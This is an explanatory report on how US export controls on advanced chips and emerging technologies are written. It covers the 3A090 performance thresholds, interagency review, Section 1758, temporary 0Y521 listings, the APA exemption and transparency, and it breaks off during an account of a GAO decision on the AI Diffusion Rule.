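# Transparency and interagency coordination in export control rulemaking for advanced technologies

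## What export control lists are and who writes them

Export controls are laws that restrict what people may sell, send or disclose to foreigners. Governments use them mainly to keep military technology from rivals. Officials usually publish a list of items, and anyone who wants to ship one of them to certain places must apply for a license first. One list covers weapons. Another covers dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses, including advanced chips, chipmaking tools and quantum computers. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons exports, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the dual-use controls.

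The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the dual-use controls, defines its terms broadly. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Releasing such information to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, even if nothing leaves the country. Sending an item from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and changing its user or its use within one foreign country is an "in-country transfer". BIS can require a license for any of these.

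Modern U.S. export controls began in 1940, when Congress let the president restrict exports of military equipment. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) dates the first comprehensive peacetime system to an act of 1949. The Export Administration Act of 1979 later became the basis for dual-use controls, but it had an expiry date and lapsed for the last time in 2001. For the next seventeen years, presidents kept the system going by declaring a national emergency and invoking the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. ECRA, which has no expiry date, replaced this stopgap in August 2018.

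### From the list to the license

BIS implements ECRA through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Software entries have a D instead of the A, and technology entries have an E. Many entries copy lists that governments agree on through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the United States wrote 3A090 on its own.

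An exporter first works out which entry, if any, describes the product. The entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability. The exporter then checks the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Country Chart*, a grid with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top, where an X marks a license requirement. Some entries, including 3A090, name most of their destinations directly, so exporters mostly don't need the chart for them. An entry also shows which license exceptions are available. These let an exporter ship without applying for a license if the transaction meets set conditions.

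Exports to some buyers require a license whatever the chart shows. The Entity List names foreign parties that the government reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, according to *Export Controls* (2025) by the GAO, the audit office of Congress. In October 2023, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 13 Chinese entities that were developing advanced chips. In September 2025, BIS published a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed parties. It suspended that rule in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through 10 January 2027.

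Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most advanced chips, so US export controls would reach little of the chip trade if they covered only goods leaving the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods made abroad with US technology or tools. A foreign-made chip can fall under the rule if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant with a major component that is itself such a product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) describes exceeding the control thresholds without US technology, software and tools as "extremely challenging". If that is right, very few chips at this level fall outside US jurisdiction, wherever they are made.

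### Four things a rule can change

A new rule can change which items are on the list, which destinations need a license, which users or uses need one, or how officials judge applications. These are separate decisions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tighten one while loosening another. On 19 November 2026, BIS made all four kinds of change in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This was an interim final rule, meaning that it took legal effect before public comment.

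The November rule changed the items by removing entry 4E091, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry covered the weights of certain AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). BIS had created it as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025 at the end of the Biden administration.

The rules on destinations changed more. The AI Diffusion Rule had required a license for the most powerful chips worldwide. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, so the published entry did not show what BIS was enforcing. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during that period which parts still applied. The November rule went back to requiring licenses for three country groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5, the last of which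 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS then added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in those five countries without a license if the exporter reports the transaction.

The new control on uses concerns data centers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent time on one in another country. Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center, anywhere, that provides a significant volume of computing power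 to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS left out commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

BIS chose to review these data-center applications case by case. For other exports it has used a presumption of denial, which means officials refuse an application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Switching from one standard to the other can open or close a market without any change to the items, destinations or users covered.

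### Reading entry 3A090

Entry 3A090 uses a formula and numerical thresholds to determine which chips are controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the entry's present paragraphs .a and .b in October 2023 through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published in the Federal Register. BIS had learned that chips not covered by the original limits could train AI models nearly as well as those that were. Its correction to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures* (February 2025) gives the formula and thresholds in full, and Morrison Foerster's list of the November 2026 changes includes none to either.

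The central measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs an AI model. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count a multiply-accumulate as two operations on their datasheets, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the datasheet figure. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length puts the different formats on one scale. If the formats give different results, the exporter uses the highest. The exporter then adds up the TPP of all the processing units on the chip.

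A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the logic dies made with modern non-planar transistors. The two together decide where a chip falls:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

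The datasheet for the large-server version of Nvidia's H100, for example, lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data. BIS counts only dense matrices, which halves the figure to 989.5 and gives a TPP of 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The TPP is the same at 8 bits because the chip is twice as fast. At 64 bits the datasheet figure is 67, for a TPP of 4,288. That is below the 4,800 threshold, but the highest TPP decides. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.4. Its TPP and performance density are both more than three times their .a thresholds.

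Density matters because a designer could otherwise avoid the control by splitting a large chip into smaller ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density of 19.4 would keep it under 3A090.a. A tenth of an H100, with a TPP of 1,583, would not be covered. BIS set the limit in the new data-center control at an aggregate TPP of 12 million, which equals 758 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of companies training leading models.

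An H100 chip bound for China needs a license. One bound for Malaysia needs a license unless the recipient qualifies for the exclusion for US companies. One bound for Germany normally does not need a license unless the buyer has a Chinese parent company or the exporter knows that the chip will go into a data center serving Chinese customers above the limit.

The entry's paragraphs .a and .b exclude chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming chips, if their TPP is below 4,800. Paragraph .c covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors, if it moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. This memory requires a license only for Macau and the D:5 countries.

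A long note covers factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Such a factory may have no reliable way to find out a chip's TPP, and BIS found that designers trying to evade the controls could misstate it. The factory must therefore presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a. It can overcome the presumption with figures from a designer that BIS recognizes or, if the packaging meets certain conditions, by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS has kept adjusting this note. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) changed a single date in it to give designers until 31 December to apply for approval. In November, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in certain countries.

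### Who writes the rules

Under ECRA the Secretary of Commerce keeps the list of controlled items in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and with other agencies as appropriate. The departments want different things from controls, though each contains people who would disagree with a one-line version:

- Commerce wants to protect national security without giving up more sales and technological leadership than it has to. BIS's stated mission includes economic objectives alongside security ones.
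- Defense wants to preserve the US military's lead and to keep useful technology out of adversaries' weapons.
- Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, wants to stop the spread of anything that helps build a bomb.
- State wants controls that allies will accept and that fit US commitments abroad, including those on human rights.
- The White House wants controls to serve the president's wider policy, including whatever he is negotiating with the country concerned. Its National Security Council coordinates the departments, and its budget office circulates significant draft rules.

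The statute is an imperfect guide to who writes the rules. When BIS released the November 2026 rule, it stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. (A recent executive order substitutes "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence".) ECRA does not name Treasury among the departments to be consulted on the list. The rule also lets the Secretary of Commerce add further countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. It names no role for Defense or Energy in that decision.

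Openness can improve an export control rule, but it can also warn the rule's targets. Congress exempted the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual duty to propose rules and take comments first, but BIS often invites comments anyway. Its note for chip factories, for example, answered a common request from commenters for clearer guidance on checking a chip's performance. The guidance it replaced shows the risk of openness. BIS had told factories to be suspicious of chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the control thresholds, and described how a customer might order a chip just under the published number and have another company package it into something more powerful.

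Wide consultation can improve a decision, but it can also delay or block it. Defense may know what a chip would do in a missile program, and State may know that an ally is about to sell the same thing. BIS is unlikely to know both without asking. But every department consulted needs time to answer, and one that objects can hold up a rule while the chips it would cover continue to ship. In ECRA, Congress called for a system that is "transparent, predictable, and timely", and for the security and foreign policy agencies to share information seamlessly. It also allowed the government to use its powers under the act only to further all of the act's objectives, but did not say which take priority when they conflict.

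## How a new US control is written, from proposal to publication

A new US control begins when someone in or near the government suggests that a technology is too dangerous to export freely. Officials turn the suggestion into technical parameters, and other departments comment on the draft. If the draft counts as significant, it then goes to OIRA, the unit of the White House budget office that circulates such rules to other agencies and clears them. The public sees little of this process before BIS publishes the rule.

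| Stage | Who can stop the control | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | BIS, by not pursuing the idea | A notice asking for ideas, if BIS issues one |
| Drafting | BIS or the White House | A title and target date, if the rule is on Commerce's regulatory agenda |
| Interagency review of the draft rule | The White House; also Defense or State, for a temporary "0Y521" listing | Nothing more |
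| OIRA clearance | OIRA or the president | The draft's title, the date OIRA received it and a short abstract |
| Publication | The Secretary of Commerce or the president | The full text, sometimes only days before it takes effect |

Drafting a control mostly means finding properties that an exporter can check. An exporter can work out from a datasheet whether a chip's TPP reaches 4,800, whereas "advanced chip" would be useless as a legal category. BIS's Export Administration division, which also reviews license applications, develops the policies and issues the regulations, according to GAO. BIS doesn't always write the draft, though. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule on data centers.

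The other departments' legal power over a draft depends on the type of listing. For ordinary entries, ECRA requires Commerce only to consult them, so Commerce can legally go ahead over an objection. A temporary listing needs the "concurrence" of Defense and State, so either can block it. A department that loses an argument over an ordinary entry can still take the dispute to the White House, or object again when OIRA circulates the draft.

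Under Executive Order 12866, an agency generally cannot publish a significant rule until OIRA has finished reviewing it, and disputes that OIRA can't settle go to the president. OIRA announces which drafts it has received, but the announcements explain very little. In February 2026 it received a draft on AI chips under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation", as Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking, reported in *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). In March it received a final rule called "Revisions to the EAR". The blog's *BIS Sends EAR Revision Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reproduces the entire official abstract, which is one sentence saying that BIS "amends the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)".

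Rules that officials judge "not significant" skip this review, and the judgments can seem odd to outsiders. The budget office classed the 2018 and 2020 requests for ideas about new controls from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as significant, though neither changed anyone's obligations. A January 2020 rule that required licenses for a type of software, for every destination except Canada, was not classed as significant, and neither was the November 2026 rule in which BIS extended the suspension of its restrictions on affiliates of listed parties.

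A new control can take effect within days of its announcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the data-center rule on 15 November 2026 and, according to Morrison Foerster, filed the text for public inspection the next day. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public then had 60 days to comment.

### What Section 1758 requires

In 2018 Congress tried to make the search for new technologies more systematic. Section 1758 of ECRA directs the president to establish and lead a "regular, ongoing interagency process" for identifying emerging and foundational technologies, in coordination with the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and with other agency heads as appropriate.

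Under the U.S. Code, to qualify as "emerging" or "foundational", a technology must be essential to national security and must not already belong to any of several classes of critical technology that other controls cover. The statute does not explain what distinguishes the two terms. In practice, the second condition leaves items that BIS controls only for reasons such as anti-terrorism or crime control, plus everything designated EAR99, the label for items that are subject to the EAR but have no entry on the Commerce Control List. Most ordinary commercial goods are EAR99.

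The process must draw on public information and on classified information, including what the Director of National Intelligence provides. It must also use what the government learns from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign investments for security risks, and from BIS's advisory committees of outside experts. Officials then have to take three things into account:

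- how the technology is developing in foreign countries
- what a control might do to its development in the United States
- how well a control would limit its spread abroad.

All three can count against a control. If companies in several other countries already sell a technology, a US license requirement may cost American companies sales and research money while barely slowing the technology's spread.

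The statute requires a notice and comment period when BIS identifies technologies to control, but it doesn't repeat that requirement for the rule that imposes the control. BIS can therefore ask for comments on a broad field of technology and later publish a binding entry whose wording no commenter has seen.

Once the process has identified a technology, the Secretary of Commerce "shall" establish appropriate controls. These must at least include a license requirement for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, a group that includes China. The Secretary may set the level of control in coordination with Defense and State. The statute doesn't name Energy here, though it does in the identification process. BIS can also impose interim controls, including by informing a particular person that an export needs a license. Such a notice can bind one company without its competitors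 knowing about it. The Secretary need not require licenses for certain ordinary transactions, such as selling a finished item that the company generally makes available to its customers, or contributing to an industry standard.

The Secretary of State must then propose that the relevant multilateral regime add the technology to its control list. If the regime hasn't done so after three years, the US control doesn't lapse automatically, but the agency in charge may decide whether national security justifies keeping it.

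Commerce must report on all this to CFIUS and eight congressional committees every 180 days. In June 2025, GAO reported that Congress had received ten of these reports since 2018. About 13 would have been due on that schedule. The statute does not require Commerce to publish these reports.

Although the statute puts the president in charge, BIS's Emerging Technology Steering Committee leads the bureau's work on Section 1758, according to Appendix I of GAO's report. The appendix lists Defense, Energy and State as the committee's core members. The departments use the committee to identify technologies and develop possible control parameters, so they can influence an entry well before they receive a finished draft rule. GAO based this account on BIS's descriptions of its own work and did not assess how well the committee performs. The appendix doesn't cover how the committee reaches decisions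 or whether one member can block a proposal.

### What Section 1758 has produced

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened its first comment period three months after ECRA became law. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, published on 19 November 2018, listed 14 "representative" categories: biotechnology, AI, navigation and timing, microprocessors, advanced computing, data analytics, quantum technology, logistics, additive manufacturing (3D printing), robotics, brain-computer interfaces, hypersonics, advanced materials and surveillance. Some of the subcategories covered whole industries. AI alone had eleven subcategories, with examples such as speech recognition, machine translation and teaching systems.

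BIS wanted help identifying specific technologies within the categories and was not proposing to control every technology in them. It initially gave the public 30 days to answer seven questions, including how to define an emerging technology, how far development had come in other countries, how particular controls would affect US technological leadership, and at what stage of maturity a technology should become a candidate for control. BIS expected proposed rules with new list entries to follow.

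The notice on foundational technologies, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020), came 21 months later. It gave examples rather than a list of categories. The examples included chipmaking equipment, lasers, sensors and underwater systems, and BIS linked them to military innovation in China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS suggested that illicit attempts to buy an item might show that a foreign military depended on US technology. One of the notice's eight questions was whether controls on users and uses might work in place of controls on the technology itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies; Correction* (2020) later moved the comment deadline from 26 October to 9 November.

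Companies had reason to follow this process closely because identifying a technology as foundational could also trigger mandatory reporting of some foreign investments, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Commerce Seeks Comments on Foundational Technologies, Potential Export Controls and CFIUS Impacts* (2020). Wiley also noted that BIS had not yet issued a rule related to the 2018 notice.

The controls that did follow were much narrower than the notices. In August 2022 BIS added four technologies that it said met the Section 1758 criteria. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies* describes them:

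- gallium oxide substrates, and diamond substrates, which are two base materials for semiconductors that can handle high voltages and temperatures
- design software for chips with gate-all-around transistors, the type used in the newest generation of chips
- technology for pressure gain combustion, which could make gas turbine engines more efficient.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had already agreed to control all four items in December 2021. BIS would normally have added them to its list along with the other items agreed at that meeting. The Section 1758 label explains why BIS published these four ahead of the rest, but it is weak evidence that BIS identified them through the new process.

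BIS has since controlled technologies from several of the 2018 categories. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* reports that its September 2024 rule covered quantum computers, additive manufacturing equipment and chipmaking tools. That rule resulted from work with allied governments.

The regulatory agenda, a twice-yearly list of departments' planned rules, shows how slowly the remaining Section 1758 work has moved. The spring 2025 edition had three entries on emerging or Section 1758 technologies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*. BIS planned to issue one of them, "Section 1758 Technologies Controls", in December 2025. OIRA received a draft six months later, on 4 June 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB*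 (2026) quotes the agenda's description, that the rule "proposes changes based on Section 1758 technology controls", and finds it too vague to tell whether the rule would matter to the blog's readers.

Commerce updated the agenda in July 2026, according to MLex's *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* summarizes the new edition, in which a rule on "certain critical technologies" was still pending. It was now a proposed rule, although OIRA had listed the June draft as an interim final rule. The difference matters to exporters because a proposed rule is not binding. Commerce had withdrawn a rule on brain-computer interfaces and another on unspecified emerging technologies. Brain-computer interfaces were among the 14 categories of 2018, so that part of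 the process took more than seven years and produced no control.

### The 0Y521 route

BIS has a faster way to list a technology that no existing entry describes. It created the 0Y521 series of temporary entries in April 2012, six years before Section 1758. The Y stands for any of the five letters used in classification numbers, such as D for software, so temporary software entries go under 0D521. Commerce can add an item if Defense and State agree that it may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify controlling it.

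A temporary entry lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed the control to the relevant multilateral regime. To extend it beyond three years, the Under Secretary who heads BIS must determine that doing so serves national security or foreign policy. If the entry expires before BIS moves the item to a permanent one, the item becomes EAR99 and most exporters can ship it without a license.

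BIS used the series in January 2020 for software that helps analysts find objects in satellite and aerial images. The entry, which appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), covers software specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model suited to images. The software must do all of the following:

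1. give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, so as to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore
2. adjust the examples of the object to a common scale, color and rotation
3. train the network on the examples
4. use the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

The entry was narrow because the software had to meet every condition. A program that met all the others but lacked a graphical interface would fall outside it. Exporters of covered software needed a license for every destination except Canada, and the only license exception was for the US government itself. An official signed the rule on 17 December 2019, and it took effect when BIS published it on 6 January 2020. Comments were due two months later.

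The government sent its proposal to Wassenaar within the first year, but the pandemic kept members from meeting formally in 2020 and limited their discussions in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the control each January, and its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended it to 6 January 2023. BIS was preparing to make the control permanent at that point, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Again Renews Temporary Export Control Classification on AI Software* (2022).

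It appears to have lapsed instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the official table of temporary entries, still gives 6 January 2023 as the date on which the software becomes EAR99 unless BIS acts. The table's amendment history ends in January 2022. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a private copy from June 2026, has the same text. BIS evidently leaves old entries in the table, which also contains an epoxy whose date passed in November 2016. An exporter who looked only at the item descriptions could easily think both controls were current.

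When the software control came out, the law firm Akin Gump wrote in *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020) that it was not one of the emerging-technology controls BIS was studying under ECRA. Two years later, however, BIS called its actions "consistent with" Section 1758 and cited the section's rules on multilateral proposals. Akin Gump's reading fits the 2020 rule better, because in that rule BIS relied on the older 0Y521 procedure and did not mention Section 1758. Section 1758 has produced so few other controls that counting this one noticeably changes the total.

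### Why so few controls

Some of the early delay came about because the key terms were hard to define. BIS asked the public what "emerging technology" meant in 2018 and what "foundational technology" meant in 2020. The law firm Thompson Hine wrote in *BIS Publishes Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Identify and Review Controls* (2020) that the second notice showed a change of strategy, with BIS "relying more on industry" for definitions and categories. BIS now calls both kinds "Section 1758 technologies". AI software is especially hard to define because the same methods can find tanks in satellite images and tumors in medical scans.

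But BIS has also delayed controls whose parameters were ready. The spring 2025 agenda included a rule on metal powders for 3D printing, certain programmable chips, tools that deposit tungsten or ruthenium on chips, and telecommunications surveillance equipment. Export Compliance Daily quotes BIS as saying these controls came from "extensive discussions with international partners", some of whom had already put them into force. BIS aimed to publish the rule in July 2025. A year later, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the agenda listed it as a long-term action, which means Commerce expected no action on it within twelve months. The delay can't be mainly due to difficulty in describing the technology.

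Lack of staff is a better explanation for delays of this kind. GAO found that Export Administration, the division that writes the rules and reviews license applications, had 217 positions in fiscal year 2013 and 218 in 2024. Between 2013 and 2023, the license applications it processed rose by 53 percent, to 37,943 a year, and annual additions to the Entity List rose from 185 to 465. BIS's funding roughly doubled from 2013 to 2024, but nearly all of its new positions went to enforcement and to a new office that deals with foreign technology in US communications networks. GAO doesn't say how many Export Administration staff work on new controls. Conditions seem to have worsened since. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), by another law firm, Miller & Chevalier, reports significant staff turnover and a long government shutdown, and says BIS has engaged less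 with the public and processed licenses more slowly.

Still, BIS had enough staff to write long and technically difficult chip rules in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The staff shortage seems to have forced it to choose among rules, and the Section 1758 work often got lower priority.

Outsiders can't tell whether disagreement between departments has stopped many proposals or almost none, because proposals that fail in the Steering Committee leave no public record. GAO documented friction between BIS and the reviewing agencies, but it concerned license applications, which is not enough to assume the same pattern for draft rules. The 0Y521 series gives a little indirect evidence. It requires no prior public comment, and the 2020 software rule did not need OIRA clearance either. Yet every amendment to the official table since ECRA became law concerns that one piece of software.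 If public procedure were the main obstacle, BIS would probably have used this route more often. The obstacle more likely lies at a stage inside the government where outsiders can't distinguish between staff shortages, disagreement and caution.

BIS may also have been right to move carefully. The statute requires it to consider foreign development and harm to US research, and in the 2018 notice it said it wanted effective controls that would not damage US leadership in science and manufacturing. A broad control on machine translation or 3D printing would have restricted thousands of harmless products. The four controls of 2022 were narrow, and the other Wassenaar members had agreed to them, so foreign competitors were less likely to take the lost sales. But a preference for narrow controls doesn't by itself explain why there were so few, since fourteen broad categories could have yielded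 dozens of narrow ones. A preference for waiting until other countries agree explains the number better, and whether that was sound depends on what China and others acquired in the meantime.

BIS can also control a new technology without using Section 1758. "AI chipsets" appeared in the 2018 notice, but BIS restricted them in October 2022 with an interim final rule under its general ECRA powers, which allow it to add an item to the control list without taking comments first. Section 1758 adds a comment period, a proposal to a multilateral regime and regular reports to Congress, but gives BIS little authority it doesn't already have. Officials who urgently want a control therefore have good reason to use the general powers instead, so the number of Section 1758 rules is a poor measure of how many emerging technologies the United States controls.

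## What US law requires to be made public

Congress exempted BIS from most of the procedures that other US agencies must follow. BIS must still publish rules that apply to exporters in general, and the president must notify two congressional committees in advance. The law rarely entitles the public to see a rule before BIS publishes it.

### The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act

Most federal agencies write rules under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. Under section 553, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, an agency first publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Interested people can then send in written arguments. After considering them, the agency publishes the rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before it takes effect. Anyone can also petition the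 agency to issue a new rule or change an old one. A separate chapter of the act lets a company harmed by a rule ask a federal court to strike it down, for example because the agency skipped the comment period, misread its statute or gave no sensible reason for the rule.

The comment period doesn't apply to rules involving a "military or foreign affairs function of the United States". An agency can also skip it for "good cause", if asking for comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It must then explain this finding in the rule, and a court can reject the explanation. Congress can remove the APA's requirements in a later statute, but the Congressional Research Service (2016) notes that it must do so expressly.

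The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*, part of the Export Control Reform Act, exempts functions exercised under that law from the rulemaking, hearing and judicial review sections of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), with narrow exceptions that mainly concern penalties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore doesn't have to propose a rule, consider comments or wait 30 days before a rule takes effect. The APA gives exporters no right to petition BIS for a change or to challenge a control as arbitrary.

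The exemption also removes a duty under another statute to analyze how a rule will affect small businesses, because that duty applies only when the law requires an agency to propose the rule first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the exemption and prepared no such analysis for its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that made it easier to get licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

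Congress did not exempt export controls from section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to publish rules of general application in the Federal Register. An agency can't hold anyone to a rule it should have published but didn't, unless that person had actual notice of its terms. BIS therefore can't enforce a secret control list against exporters in general, though it can bind one company by notifying it directly.

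### How the exemption outlived its original reasons

Congress first exempted export controls from the APA in 1949. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991), Congress gave two reasons: the controls were a temporary extension of wartime measures, and they were closely tied to foreign policy and national security.

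The Export Administration Act of 1979 kept the exemption but added a statement of congressional intent, which exporters couldn't enforce in court. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, Commerce was to issue new controls in proposed form "to the extent practicable", with a meaningful opportunity for comment before they took effect. If a control had to take effect at once, Commerce was to invite comments afterwards, consider them fully and reissue the rule in final form.

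The Administrative Conference, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, recommended repealing the exemption in June 1991. Its Recommendation 91-2 pointed out that a program more than forty years old was no longer temporary. Much of Commerce's work on exports resembled ordinary licensing, and the department could benefit from public comments as other agencies did. It also had little incentive to explain itself, since courts rarely examined its decisions. Exporters often couldn't find out why it had refused a license or predict how it would handle the next application.

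The Conference wanted export controls to be treated somewhat differently from other regulation. The APA's exception for military and foreign affairs would still cover some rules. All court challenges would go to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, so that its judges could build expertise. The Conference also wanted Congress to keep the 1979 statement on public comment, to discourage Commerce from using the foreign affairs exception for every rule.

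When Congress passed ECRA in 2018, it kept the exemption but left the 1979 statement out of the new section on procedure. BIS can therefore leave a rule "interim" indefinitely without violating that section.

Section 1758 of ECRA, on emerging and foundational technologies, is the main exception to BIS's freedom to issue rules without public comment. ECRA itself requires this comment period, so the APA exemption doesn't remove it. But the text in FindLaw sets no minimum length for the period and doesn't require BIS to respond to comments. A company that thought BIS had run a token comment period couldn't challenge it under the APA.

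### From proposed rules to private letters

BIS can announce a change in policy in several ways, which differ in how much the public sees and when:

| Instrument | When the public sees it | Formal comments | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | Before it binds anyone | Before it takes effect | Controls on foreign military and intelligence users, July 2024 |
| Interim final rule | Usually at or shortly before its effective date | Usually after it takes effect | Data-center rule, November 2026 |
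| Final rule without comment | At or shortly before its effective date | None | H200 rule, January 2026 |
| Published guidance | When BIS posts it | None | Guidance on companies with Chinese parents, May 2026 |
| Press release | When Commerce issues it | None | Non-enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 |
| "Is informed" letter | Perhaps never | None | Letter to Nvidia, August 2022 |

The ranking is approximate because it depends heavily on dates. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule that formally took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies didn't have to comply with most of it until 15 May. That gave them four months to object to a finished text, longer than many proposed rules allow.

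BIS also loosens controls through final rules without inviting public comment. The H200 rule, published and effective on 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips with a TPP below 21,000, on conditions that included testing by an independent US laboratory. BIS also used such rules to suspend its restrictions on affiliates of listed companies and to extend the suspension, although it had invited comments on the restrictions themselves.

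Guidance is supposed to explain existing rules, but it can have as much effect as a new rule. For years, a 2009 BIS opinion on remote computing allowed Chinese companies to rent restricted chips abroad. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, but never proposed it as a rule for public comment.

The least open instrument is the "is informed" letter, named after the EAR provisions that require a license once BIS has informed an exporter that it needs one. On 26 August 2022 the US government informed Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. The public learned of the requirement five days later because Nvidia, a listed company, disclosed it to investors and warned that it could lose about $400 million in sales that quarter.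 BIS published general controls on advanced chips in October. A privately owned company might have had no reason to disclose the letter, and a competitor that had not received one could have kept selling a similar chip until October.

### GAO's decision on the AI Diffusion press release

On 13 May 2025, two days before the AI Diffusion Rule's main compliance date, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. In November, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress.

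The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) does not exempt export control rules from the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Before a new rule can take effect, the agency must send it to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove it. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) explains that if Congress passes a disapproval resolution and the president signs it, the rule has no effect and the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same form".

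GAO answered in decision B-337935, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026). It first distinguished Commerce's plan to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule from its decision not to enforce the rule in the meantime, both announced in the press release. GAO agreed with Commerce that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, because Commerce had taken none of the legal steps to carry it out.

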